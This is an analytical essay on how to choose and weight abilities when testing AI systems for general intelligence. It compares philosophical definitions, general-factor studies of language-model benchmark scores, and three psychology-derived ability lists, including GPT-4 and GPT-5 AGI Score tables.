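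We can avoid this reference to people by choosing abilities that are useful for many different goals. This criterion also fits Chilson and Schwitzgebel's preferred definition of intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments through the use of information. Arithmetic easily qualifies because it helps with cooking, building and tax returns. Reading tokens qualifies for language models because so much of their work arrives as text. Reaction time matters for driving but not for proving theorems. Burnell and colleagues want testers to record response speed for every faculty, but they don't count it as a faculty itself because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Musical skill mostly doesn't qualify, although some parts of it are more widely useful. For example, a good ear for pitch and rhythm also helps a listener follow speech.

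Whether LiDAR counts as an ability depends on what the tester means by it. The laser is equipment, like a pair of glasses, and equipment can be useful for many goals without being an ability. But working out from thousands of reflected points that a cyclist is about to turn is information processing. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar line by leaving out touch and motor skills, in order to measure the mind and not its sensors and actuators. That line is hard to maintain for a skill like playing the piano, where the fingers are actuators but the timing of the notes comes from the brain.

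The bigger difficulty is how to count goals. Driving in Leeds and driving in Lyon could be one goal or two. Someone can make musical skill look as broad as arithmetic by dividing musical goals finely enough, into accompanying a singer, tuning a piano, writing a jingle and so on.

An ability might instead be worth measuring because it helps its owner acquire others, which is close to the idea that intelligence is efficient learning. Hernández-Orallo suggests that some abilities build on others in much the same way regardless of who or what has them, since it seems hard to multiply without being able to add. Reading tokens does best on this criterion, because language models learned most of what they can do from text. Musical skill does badly, because learning one instrument, such as the violin, mainly helps with learning similar ones. Arithmetic gets a mixed result, because adding fluently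 makes algebra easier for a child to learn but doesn't enable a pocket calculator to learn anything.

The order in which abilities develop also varies more than the example of addition suggests. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) describes AI systems that could solve very hard college-level mathematics problems but struggled with some basic arithmetic. This criterion undervalues abilities that develop last, too. Composing a symphony may not lead to any further ability, while knowing the alphabet leads to many, yet most people would consider the symphony better evidence of intelligence.

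If an ability counts whenever we care about its results, all five cases pass. People want correct payslips, cars that brake in time, and music. They also want their country's sprinters to win medals, so sprinting counts again under this criterion. The criterion is a reasonable way to decide what is worth measuring, but it can't show that an ability is part of intelligence.

Arithmetic comes closest to meeting all four criteria, yet hardly anyone thinks a calculator is intelligent. Meeting the criteria can therefore show, at most, that an ability should be tested alongside many others. Usefulness for many goals seems the best of the four for choosing those abilities, as long as testers count only what a system achieves by using information. But someone still has to decide which goals count and how much each matters.

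### Familiar and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, argue that nobody can decide which abilities count as intelligence without being arbitrary. They criticise what they call the linear model, which ranks all intelligent beings on one scale. The model places narrow AI, such as a chess program, below people, AGI level with them, and superintelligence above them.

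To build such a scale, someone would have to divide mental work into types of task, give each type a weight, score a system on all of them and combine the results into a single number, such as 3.56. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that a different set of types and weights would be about as plausible and give a very different result.

A small invented example shows how much the weights can matter. Suppose a machine scores 90 on written problems and 30 on everyday visual scenes, while a person scores 60 and 80. If w is the weight on written problems, the total is

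S = w × written + (1 − w) × visual.

The machine wins by 72 to 66 with w = 0.7, but the person wins by 72 to 54 with w = 0.4, and neither weight is obviously wrong.

The argument still allows some comparisons. If one system does at least as well as another on every type of task, and better on some, it will score higher whatever positive weights the tester chooses. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves accept that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. But in most interesting comparisons between people and machines, each does better on some tasks, so the ranking can depend on the weights.

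They also object to using people as the standard. Commentators treated chess mastery as a high point of human intellect until machines achieved it, then decided it was not enough. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, and nobody has explained why they should not be the standard instead.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose replacing the linear scale with a distinction between familiar and strange intelligence. An intelligence is familiar to the extent that it resembles ours, in its behavior or its mechanisms. Dogs are more familiar than octopuses in most respects, and AI is stranger than either. A strange intelligence may far exceed people at one task, fall far below them at another, and make mistakes few people would make, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle.

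One absurd mistake does not prove that a system lacks general intelligence, any more than optical illusions prove that people lack it. Nor does a high IQ score prove that a system has it. A developer could misuse this sensible advice by excusing every failure as strangeness, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel claim only that such mistakes are not decisive on their own. A system that fails most tasks of some kind lacks that ability, however odd its mistakes look. Their distinction between familiar and strange intelligence also means that the designer of a test battery has to decide whether to test more than typical human abilities. Tests limited to those abilities partly measure how familiar a system is, and would miss an ability such as interpreting LiDAR data.

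### Whether AI is already broad enough

In February 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the data scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in *Nature* that language models already had human-level general intelligence. They require both breadth and depth. Breadth means "abilities across multiple domains–mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning, creative tasks", as quoted by the philosopher Edward Feser in Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*. Depth means strong performance in those domains. To decide how much is enough, they compare a system with people, who clearly have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator, which clearly does not. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports that they concede any exact threshold is arbitrary.

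Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, San Diego, describes three levels of evidence for general intelligence used by four researchers who worked together there. The lowest is conversation good enough to pass a Turing test. The second includes gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. The four judged that the best models had reached the first two levels, and noted that few people reach the third. They do not require perfection, mastery of everything or a human way of thinking. They also treat speed, efficiency and profitability as possible results of general intelligence, not as part of its definition. By these criteria, reaction time and LiDAR are unnecessary, musical skill could count as a creative task, and arithmetic alone is far too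 narrow.

In a comment at Daily Nous, Daniel Story complains that the article's standard shifts. The article first describes general intelligence as handling "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", and then treats requiring a body as human bias. It points out that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not reduce his intelligence, but this only shows that someone can lose the use of his muscles and stay intelligent. Controlling movement is still information processing, so by Hernández-Orallo's definition it is a cognitive ability, and the article needs a better reason to leave it out.

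Feser objects that their definition is circular if "cognitive" just means "requiring intelligence". He also says that intelligence makes mathematics and language possible but itself consists in forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. The second objection is not a serious problem for testing, because tests always measure something through its effects. The circularity matters more, because without an independent meaning for "cognitive" there is no rule for adding a sixth domain to the list or removing one of the five.

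Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus think the four ask for the wrong kind of breadth. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence that carries over to new situations, and that high scores on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) do not establish it. They cite an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as people but used different criteria, and stayed confident when the evidence was thin and people held back. This is good evidence that people and models can give the same answers while judging in different ways. But a test that scored confidence as well as verdicts would have revealed the difference, so the experiment is mainly an argument for better tests.

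Quattrociocchi and colleagues agree with the four on one point, that economic value should not define general intelligence. So it is odd that they cite forecasts of small productivity gains as evidence against AGI. Those gains depend on how firms use AI as well as on what it can do.

The two sides may also mean different things by the same phrase. Carnap found this in old disputes about probability, where some writers meant how strongly evidence supports a claim and others meant how often something happens in the long run. Similarly, a system could perform well in many domains but cope badly with new situations, and a set of tests that measured one of these abilities well might measure the other poorly.

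In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) objects to relying on behaviour at all. He argues that we know language models work by predicting tokens, and that this is enough to explain what they do without supposing that they are intelligent. He would accept that a machine had general intelligence only if its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour. That standard is too strict, because a complete account of any machine's mechanism would explain its behaviour, however intelligent the machine was. People would fail it too if neuroscientists ever fully explained the brain.

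### Measuring any system on common terms

Psychologists who test animals already have to compare very different minds. In *Universal psychometrics*, Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and Hernández-Lloreda (2014) proposed extending such comparisons to what they call the machine kingdom. This kingdom includes people, animals, robots and programs, as well as hybrids, such as people with machine enhancements, and groups, such as swarms.

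The tester first defines an ability as a set of tasks, M, with a scoring rule for each task μ and a weight p(μ). The difficulty of a task comes from its own computational properties and not from how many people fail it. The score of a system π is then, in its simplest form, the weighted sum of its results R:

Score(π) = Σ p(μ) × R(π, μ).

Unlike an IQ, this score doesn't depend on how a norm sample performed.

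The tester chooses an interface only after defining the ability to be tested. The interface is the form in which a particular system receives the tasks and gives its answers. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, insist that the task must stay exactly the same when the interface changes. For example, a person might see a coloured picture, while a program might receive the same information as a string of characters. The interface must not add or hide information about the task. Reaction time counts only if the definition of the ability includes speed. Otherwise, the tester should look for the pace at which the system does best.

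On this approach, tokens and LiDAR look more like interfaces than new abilities. A person can read a story on paper while a language model receives it as tokens, and both can answer the same questions about the plot. Similarly, Burnell and colleagues say that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it in print. But questions about spelling are different, because tokens can hide individual letters. LiDAR has the opposite problem, because it directly supplies distances that a person looking at a photograph has to estimate. The tester has to decide whether the ability being tested is judging distance from an image or knowing where things are.

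In an early trial, researchers gave people and simple learning algorithms the same exercises through different interfaces, and the people did not clearly do better. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded that the test could still be universal but did not measure intelligence properly. They were probably right, since the patterns were simple and the exercises involved no social behaviour. But they doubted the test mainly because people had not outperformed a simple algorithm, so they were still using human intelligence as the standard for judging it.

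Testers using universal psychometrics must also choose M and p, which Hernández-Orallo identifies as key issues in AI evaluation. Any set of tasks can define an ability, and 20 tasks can form more than a million sets. The framework can describe wine tasting as precisely as reasoning, but it doesn't determine which of them belongs in a test of intelligence or is worth measuring.

The later work by Zhou and colleagues, who include Hernández-Orallo, shows how researchers make such choices. They rate the demands of each task on 18 scales. They started with a list of 14 general capabilities, which drew on human psychology, research on animals and AI. They kept seven that suited language models, discarding auditory processing among others, and divided some of the seven to make 11 scales. They then added five for areas of knowledge and two for features that make a task harder without requiring more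 of those abilities. One of these features is volume, since ten simple additions are harder to get entirely right than one but require no more quantitative reasoning. Fast arithmetic therefore does not get its own scale. Working memory and processing speed don't get scales either, because the researchers consider them uninformative about AI.

These are reasonable choices for the 15 language models in the study, though a robot that has to listen for approaching traffic would need a different list. The best argument for the scales is that their ratings help predict which new problems a model will solve. These predictions were more accurate than those from rival methods, especially on unfamiliar tasks. This is a stronger reason to keep a scale in a machine test than its place in a theory of human abilities, but a scale that predicts success at one set of tasks may be useless for another.

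## Whether the choice of tests matters when scores rise together

Spearman argued in 1927 that if every mental test depends partly on one general factor, the content of any single test matters little. He called this principle the indifference of the indicator, where the indicator is a test's surface content, such as words, shapes or digits. The special demands of vocabulary, block puzzles and number series raise some of a person's scores and lower others, so they largely cancel out in the total, while the general factor raises or lowers all the scores together. Any two large, varied batteries should then put people in nearly the same order, even if their designers disagree about which abilities count.

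If this also held for machines, developers could swap one set of benchmarks for another and get the same ranking of systems. The argument about scope would still matter to philosophers, but much less to anyone who only wants to know which system is better.

### How closely different batteries agree

Wendy Johnson and colleagues tested the principle on people in 2004. The same people took three separate batteries of 11 to 17 tests, and the researchers extracted a general factor from each battery. The three factors correlated almost perfectly, at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00, according to *The dependability of general-factor loadings* (Floyd, Shands and colleagues, 2009).

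Johnson, te Nijenhuis and Bouchard (2008), in *Still just 1 g*, repeated the exercise with 500 Dutch seamen and five batteries, which had many tests of perception and dexterity but few verbal ones. Nearly all the general factors correlated at least 0.95 with one another. The exception was the general factor from the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which consists of four similar kinds of matrix puzzle. Its correlations with the others were as low as 0.77. Major (2010), in *The dependability of the general factor of intelligence*, reports that Johnson and colleagues attributed this to the battery's narrow content as well as its small size.

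So the principle requires tests that are varied as well as numerous. Floyd and colleagues warn that if a battery has too many tests of one ability, the special demands of that ability will not average out. Their own study had this problem. By Major's account, 43% of the tests they used to build batteries measured verbal knowledge or reading and writing. When they compared the Verbal Comprehension test with these batteries, it often had a loading of 1 or more on the general factor, as if a test of word knowledge measured general intelligence perfectly.

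It can also be unclear what a stable general factor (g) consists of. Kaufman et al. (2012), quoted in *More than just 1 g*, found that in two American test batteries, fluid reasoning was the broad ability closest to g, but the individual subtests closest to g measured learned knowledge. An analyst could therefore call g mainly reasoning or mainly knowledge, depending on whether they looked at broad abilities or individual subtests.

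The correlations near 1 are between factors, which statisticians estimate after setting aside whatever is peculiar to each test. People who use tests compare actual scores, and these agree less well. Suppose that batteries A and B each contain k tests, that every test has a variance of 1, and that any two tests correlate r, whether they come from the same battery or not. Each total is the sum of k scores. Its variance is k, for the tests themselves, plus r for each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs of different tests. The covariance between the two totals is r for each of the k² pairs that take one test from each battery. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives

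corr(A, B) = k²r / (k + k(k − 1)r) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Testers use the same formula to predict how much more reliable a longer test will be, because under these assumptions the second battery is another version of the first.

Researchers have found average correlations between tests (r) as different as 0.90 and 0.43 among language models. With four tests in each battery, the totals correlate 3.6/3.7, or about 0.97, at r = 0.90, and 1.72/2.29, or about 0.75, at r = 0.43. If the scores follow a bell curve, batteries that correlate 0.97 rank two systems in opposite orders in roughly 7% of pairs, compared with about 23% at 0.75. Adding tests raises the correlation between totals, but reaching 0.95 takes 26 tests per battery at r = 0.43, compared with three at r = 0.90.

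### One factor in benchmark scores

Researchers look for a general factor in machines by treating each language model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. Kearns (2025) describes the early attempts in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and three colleagues analysed 29 models and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. They explained the results with three factors, but the fit was poor, as they expected with so few models.

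A year later David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models. The average correlation between benchmark scores was 0.73, and one general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. They tried to group the benchmarks according to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory but could not get an acceptable fit. They thought the general factor looked more like achievement, meaning learned knowledge, than intelligence, and they found little evidence of fluid reasoning.

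The models in those studies are now old, but newer models show the same pattern. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks, including tests of graduate-level science, competition mathematics, programming, long documents and following instructions. A standard check supported a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance in scores. Every benchmark loaded highly on this factor, from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, to 0.94 for the science test GPQA Diamond.

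Under the one-factor model, these loadings imply an average correlation of about 0.75 between benchmarks. If someone split ten such benchmarks into two batteries of five, the two total scores would correlate at about 0.94. The choice of benchmarks therefore makes little difference when ranking a very mixed group of language models on this sort of task. Replacing a programming test with a mathematics test would mostly reorder models whose scores were already close.

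Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, asked whether the general factor changes over time. He collected results for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and used principal component analysis, in which the first component is the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variance as possible. On the five benchmarks with the best data, which 19 models had completed, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. This method tends to give a higher figure than factor analysis, a related method, because it does not set measurement error aside.

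Krakauer then divided the models into four periods and analysed each period separately on four benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and short programs. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the formula above to each period's average correlation.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component | Expected correlation between two such batteries |
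|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 0.91 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 0.97 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 0.92 |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | 0.75 |

Krakauer's explanation is that developers at first all improved their models in the same way, by training larger ones on more data, so all the models' skills rose together. Then developers began to specialise. From September 2024 they released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These improved more on hard mathematics and science than on simpler tasks. If this is right, the choice of benchmarks matters much more now than it did in 2023.

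The figures hardly support this story, though it is plausible. The last period has only four models, so a 95% confidence interval for a single correlation of 0.43 runs from about −0.9 to 0.98, nearly the full possible range. The 64% is also weak evidence, because four models can produce at most three components, and the first would account for at least a third of the variance even if the benchmarks had nothing in common. Krakauer acknowledges that the usual significance test cannot work with so few models and presents the result for this period as descriptive.

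The fall from 92% to 80% rests on more data, though still only eight models in one period and seven in the other. Krakauer argues that general progress cannot explain the fall, because models from the same period have similar release dates. But the second period lasted about thirteen months and the third only six, so progress had about twice as long to spread out the scores in the second period. Some benchmarks were also close to saturation by the third period, and when every model scores near the maximum, the remaining differences are largely due to chance. Both effects would lower the correlations even if no developer had specialised.

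When Krakauer pools the models from all periods, the first component on the four benchmarks always explains more than 90% of the variance. That offers little reassurance either, because the study uses only four benchmarks and extracts the component by principal component analysis. Major warns that general factors from small batteries are too inaccurate for theoretical research, especially when researchers extract them this way.

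Krakauer also finds signs that models gain one skill at the expense of another, but his method produces this result almost by itself. After he removed the first component from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations between the remainders were negative, and the average was −0.24. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so removing it is close to subtracting each model's own average from its scores. Each model's remainders must then add up to about zero, so a model that is above its average on one benchmark must be below it on others. For five equally weighted tests, this makes the average correlation between remainders about −1/4, close to Krakauer's figure. When he instead adjusted the original scores for release date, all ten correlations were positive, so models that were better at one task still tended to be better at the others.

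### Rival explanations for the general factor

Among children aged five to twelve, shoe size and vocabulary correlate strongly because both increase with age. Testers of human intelligence avoid mistaking this kind of correlation for evidence of a general factor by comparing people with others of their own age. The studies of language models, however, mostly pool old and new models, and later models tend to be better at everything because their developers had more data, more computing power and better methods.

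Krakauer checked how much progress over time contributes to the general factor by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing how far each model was above or below it. Release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in the individual benchmarks. With the time trend removed, the first component still accounted for 77% of the remaining variance in the five benchmarks, compared with 90% before. Models that score well for their release date on one benchmark therefore tend to do so on the others, so the general factor is not just a side effect of progress.

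Whether to remove the trend is debatable. If developers have been raising a real general ability, the adjustment removes part of the evidence for it, just as comparing children only with others of their own age hides that twelve-year-olds can do more than five-year-olds. But someone choosing a system today is comparing models of about the same age, which differ less from one another. Their scores on different tests also correlate less, so the choice of tests has more influence on which model comes first.

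Model size raises a similar problem. Kearns studied 4,395 openly available models on 19 reasoning tasks, such as tracking shuffled objects and spotting sarcasm. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. Controlling for the number of parameters, the values set during training, reduced it to 0.48. In one analysis, a single factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. Kearns interprets this factor as a stand-in for size, and concludes that the general factor in Ilić and Gignac's study probably was too.

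This conclusion is too strong. Size explained only about 47% of the differences between models on Kearns's dominant factor, and a correlation of 0.48 among models of equal size is still substantial. Kearns also attributes the factor's disappearance to including size in the analysis, but another result in the thesis suggests that rescaling the scores was responsible. Rescaling them to allow for guessing and for the limit at 100% was enough to split the dominant factor into three large ones, which accounted for 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variance. Adding size to the rescaled analysis barely changed these figures. Kearns also allowed the factors to correlate, so there could still be a general factor above them, as Thurstone eventually accepted for his seven human abilities.

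Shared training data could also make scores rise together. Most developers train on much the same text from the internet. When they add a large batch of textbooks, the model may learn more law, chemistry and algebra at once, even though knowing contract law doesn't help anyone balance a chemical equation. This resembles Thomson's objection to Spearman, that tests can correlate because each draws on many of the same small processes. *A gaggle of g's*, an article on their dispute, points out that Thomson accepted factor analysis as a description and doubted only the causal claims people based on it.

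The same caution is sensible for machines. Developers know which benchmarks customers and journalists look at and may prepare their models for all of them, which would also raise those scores together. To separate some of these explanations, a developer could train otherwise identical models on different mixtures of text and see whether, for example, adding only legal documents also improved chemistry scores. Researchers cannot learn this from factor analysis of finished models, however many they include.

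Adding models does not always add much evidence, because the models are not independent of one another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made 29 of Krakauer's 39 models, and a company's new model usually inherits a good deal from its last one. Many entries on public leaderboards are small variations on the same original model. Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove near-duplicates, whereas Kearns left out only models with incomplete results. Near-duplicates make a correlation look more certain than it is, even when they do not raise it. Companies may also release only the models that did well in their own tests, so the sample may not represent all the models they trained.

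Finally, the benchmarks may correlate because they are too similar. Haznitrama and colleagues chose ten standard benchmarks that had scores for more than 100 models. Three of the ten are mainly about programming or operating a computer, and none is mainly about pictures, sound or movement. The researchers describe their 75% figure as strong evidence of a general capability, but also as a sign of a fault in current testing, which is that many benchmarks measure the same thing. Both readings fit the data. A set of ten vocabulary tests would also have a strong general factor without being a measure of general intelligence.

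For the same reason, the 75% does not show that machines have a stronger general factor than people, for whom 40 to 50% is typical. Besides using more uniform tests, the machine studies include a much wider range of test-takers. A sample of people would produce much higher correlations if it included both toddlers and professors.

### Abilities that nobody has sampled

The formula for two batteries relied on a generous assumption, that a test in one battery correlates as well with the tests in the other battery as with those in its own. Let r be the average correlation within each battery, as before, and let s be the average correlation between a test in A and a test in B. The totals then correlate

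corr(A, B) = ks / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With four tests in each battery, r = 0.90 and s = 0.10, the result is 0.4/3.7, or about 0.11. Each battery would look like an excellent measure of one general factor, yet the two would rank systems almost independently. No analysis of battery A can reveal this, because s cannot be calculated from A's scores alone. To estimate s, someone has to think of the missing ability, write tests for it and give them to the same systems.

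For people, psychologists have a good answer to this worry. The positive manifold has held across very different kinds of mental test, so it is reasonable to expect the next test to fit too. For language models, the record covers only a few years and a much narrower set of tasks. The positive correlations are good evidence about similar tests, such as another programming benchmark, but little evidence about whether a system can follow an object behind a screen or recognise an approaching lorry by its sound.

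Haznitrama and colleagues provide a possible example. They gave ten models from 2025 picture puzzles similar to Raven's Matrices. The models' puzzle scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with their average scores on eleven standard benchmarks. Qwen3-VL-235B, a model that anyone can download, solved 49% of the puzzles, while GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship at the time, solved 28%. People solve about 81%.

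Ten models are too few to establish a separate ability. The true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, and several models scored close to the 12.5% they would get by guessing, so their order was partly luck. The researchers also combined the puzzles with tests of spatial memory and card sorting. The combined score correlated 0.86 with the benchmark average, so a designer who looked only at that score would think the new tests added little. Still, if models score consistently when they repeat a new test, but those scores hardly correlate with the existing total, the test probably measures something the battery has missed.

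Two perfectly correlated batteries would rank AI systems in the same order, but they could still disagree about how those systems compare with people. If every model scored 40 points lower on one battery than on the other, the first might put the best model below the average person and the second might put it above. A designer who wants to know whether machines have reached human level therefore cannot rely on the indifference of the indicator, the idea that the choice of tests doesn't matter.

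In the spatial memory test, for example, the test-taker opens boxes one at a time to find hidden tokens and loses marks for opening boxes that cannot contain one. In the harder text version, where the boxes have numbers, GPT-5 averaged a perfect 1.00 over three runs, while eleven people averaged 0.97. In the harder picture version, GPT-5 averaged 0.63 and the people 0.96. GPT-5 and the people could both see a record of their earlier moves. On this small sample, the designer's choice between text and pictures determines whether GPT-5 matches people or falls well short of them.

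## Taking the list of abilities from human psychology

Designers of test batteries for machines can borrow a list of abilities from psychologists, who have been classifying human abilities for more than a century. Nobody drew up these lists to make a particular AI system look good. Since 2019, three groups of researchers have adapted lists from different parts of psychology for AI, and a system's score can vary greatly depending on which list is used.

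### Fourteen abilities from five older lists

José Hernández-Orallo and the philosopher Karina Vold published a list of 14 cognitive abilities in 2019. They wanted the list to suit people, animals and machines, so they combined five older ones. One came from Thurstone and Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, one from research on animal cognition, and one from the main fields of AI. The other two were proposals for what a generally intelligent machine should be able to do. Hernández-Orallo describes all five in his chapter for the OECD.

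Hernández-Orallo and Vold merged entries that meant much the same thing. They kept two abilities separate if some system, natural or artificial, could conceivably master one and fail at the other. Psychologists usually group abilities by whether people's scores rise and fall together, but Hernández-Orallo thinks this could mislead anyone testing machines. Different abilities may correlate in people only because of how our species is built, and similar abilities may look separate only because different parts of the human brain handle them.

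The 14 abilities are memory, sensorimotor interaction, vision, hearing, attention, planning, language, communication, emotion and self-control, navigation, learning and abstraction, quantitative and logical reasoning, understanding other minds, and metacognition (judging one's own abilities and chances of success). Hernández-Orallo and Vold left out processing speed because they did not consider it an ability, and smell because they included only vision and hearing, as the most representative senses.

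The list would be much longer if its rule for separating abilities were applied strictly. A pocket calculator can multiply but cannot follow an argument, yet quantitative and logical reasoning share an entry. A person with amnesia may remember what they learned at school but not what happened this morning, yet memory for facts and memory for events share an entry. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that keeping abilities distinct conflicted with keeping their number manageable. The total of 14 therefore depends partly on what length seemed convenient.

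### Ten domains from human test scores

*A Definition of AGI*, from October 2025, relies mainly on CHC theory. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, who include McGrew, define AGI as AI that matches a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its mental abilities. They divide those abilities into ten domains, each worth 10% of a total called the AGI Score. The table shows the scores they gave, out of 10, to OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

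| Domain | One of the tasks | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
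| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after it has turned | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Write down a recorded talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |

Even with one main source, Hendrycks and his co-authors had to merge some abilities and split others. The version of CHC theory that Hernández-Orallo reproduces also has ten broad abilities, but not the same ten. It has one ability for long-term storage and retrieval, which the AGI Score splits into two domains, and two abilities for speed, which the AGI Score combines into one.

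The weights within each domain are also a choice. In auditory processing, for example, transcribing speech is worth 4 points, and rhythm and musical judgment are worth 1 each. In working memory, only 2 of the 10 points are for text, and the rest are for sounds, pictures or combinations of them. A model that handled text perfectly but could not see or hear would therefore score 2 out of 10, even if its memory were excellent.

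Besides touch and movement, the AGI Score leaves out specialised job skills, because the authors wanted to measure human-level intelligence rather than economic value. They point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

### Ten faculties from cognitive science

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a third list. They drew on test scores as well as brain imaging, laboratory experiments, computer models and studies of patients. These other sources can separate abilities that correlate in most people. For example, studies of human learning show that people can learn a skill by practice even when they have trouble learning facts.

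Burnell and colleagues list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning and suppressing habits. They added two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of the others, because they also wanted to know how well a system uses its faculties together.

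They tried to describe what a system can do without assuming that it works like a brain, so they don't divide memory into short-term and long-term, which they consider mechanisms of the human brain. They do separate learning from memory, since failing to take in a new fact is different from forgetting it later, but they admit that testers may struggle to tell the two apart. They put working memory under executive functions because it also requires attention and sometimes reasoning.

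The appendix to their paper divides the faculties into many narrower abilities. One is object permanence, the understanding that objects still exist when hidden, which adult IQ tests leave out. Some of these abilities overlap. The appendix lists mathematical reasoning under reasoning and mathematical problem solving under problem solving, so a tester who gave both faculties equal weight might count much the same skill twice.

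### Where the three lists disagree

The three lists share many abilities, including vision, hearing, memory and some form of reasoning. They differ more on the abilities in the next table.

| | Hernández-Orallo and Vold | *A Definition of AGI* | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Left out | One of ten domains | Not a faculty, but measured for every faculty |
| Memory | One ability | Three domains | One faculty, with working memory placed elsewhere |
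| Touch | No separate entry | Left out | Left for a later version |
| Movement | Two abilities, sensorimotor interaction and navigation | Left out, except for moving a pointer | Part of generation |
| Creativity | No separate entry | No separate domain, but some related tasks | No separate faculty, but some related abilities |
| Social understanding | Three abilities | Spread across several domains | One composite faculty |

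Some of these differences matter little if testers report a separate result for each ability, but they matter a lot in a total, because the way abilities are grouped can determine how much each one counts. The AGI Score gives every entry on its list the same weight. If the other two lists did the same, communication, emotion and self-control, and understanding other minds would make up 3/14, or about 21%, of the total for Hernández-Orallo and Vold's list, and social cognition would make up 10% for Burnell and colleagues' list. The AGI Score gives 2% to theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want, and tests other social skills within common sense and image recognition. Even if those subtests were counted as entirely social, they would make up no more than 8%.

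Very similar tasks can be used to test different abilities. Bringsjord and Schimanski's tin-can question tests creativity, but in the AGI Score a very similar task with a pencil measures how fluently a system retrieves ideas from memory. Burnell and colleagues leave out creativity because it is hard to measure objectively. People usually call something creative if it is new and good, but they may disagree about whether something entirely new is good. Burnell and colleagues do include cognitive flexibility, which contributes to creativity.

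The reasons for leaving out touch are less convincing. Hendrycks and his co-authors treat it as a matter of sensors rather than the mind, but vision and hearing, which they include, also depend on sensors. Burnell and colleagues say only that the importance of touch for intelligent behaviour is unclear, and that it could be very useful to a system that helps with cooking or manufacturing. For now, the omission mostly removes a test that language models have no means of taking, but it would be harder to defend in a test of robots.

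They have a better argument for including movement, which they count as part of generation. Deciding to pick up a cup is different from controlling the arm well enough to do it, and testing them separately lets a tester see whether a robot failed because of a bad plan or clumsy control.

### One model, many possible totals

GPT-5's published results show how much the grouping can matter. The AGI Score is a weighted average of the scores s in the ten domains, expressed as percentages:

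AGI Score = Σ wᵢsᵢ, where every weight wᵢ is 0.1.

For GPT-5, this gives 57%. The next table combines the same domain results in other ways.

| Way of combining the results | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten domains | 27% | 57% |
| The same, without speed | 27% | 60% |
| The three memory domains merged into one | 29% | 65% |
| Only the first four domains | 45% | 90% |
| Geometric mean of all ten domains | 0% | 0% |

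Merging the memory domains replaces GPT-5's scores of 4, 0 and 4 with a single score of 2.67, so its worst results affect the total less. This change is reasonable because the other two lists each have one main entry for memory. The first four domains resemble the written tests that developers often use, and a developer who relied only on them could claim that GPT-5 was almost at human level, though nobody has suggested keeping only those four. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0 because GPT-5 scored 0 for storage.

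Some changes to the list of abilities have little effect on the total. If we use the version of CHC theory in Hernández-Orallo's chapter, which has one ability for long-term memory and a separate one for reaction time, GPT-5's total is about 56%. GPT-5 also did at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten domains, so no set of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. But depending on the weights, GPT-5's total can be anywhere from 0%, if only storage counts, to 100%, if only mathematics counts. The total is therefore better evidence of progress between the two models than of how close GPT-5 was to human level.

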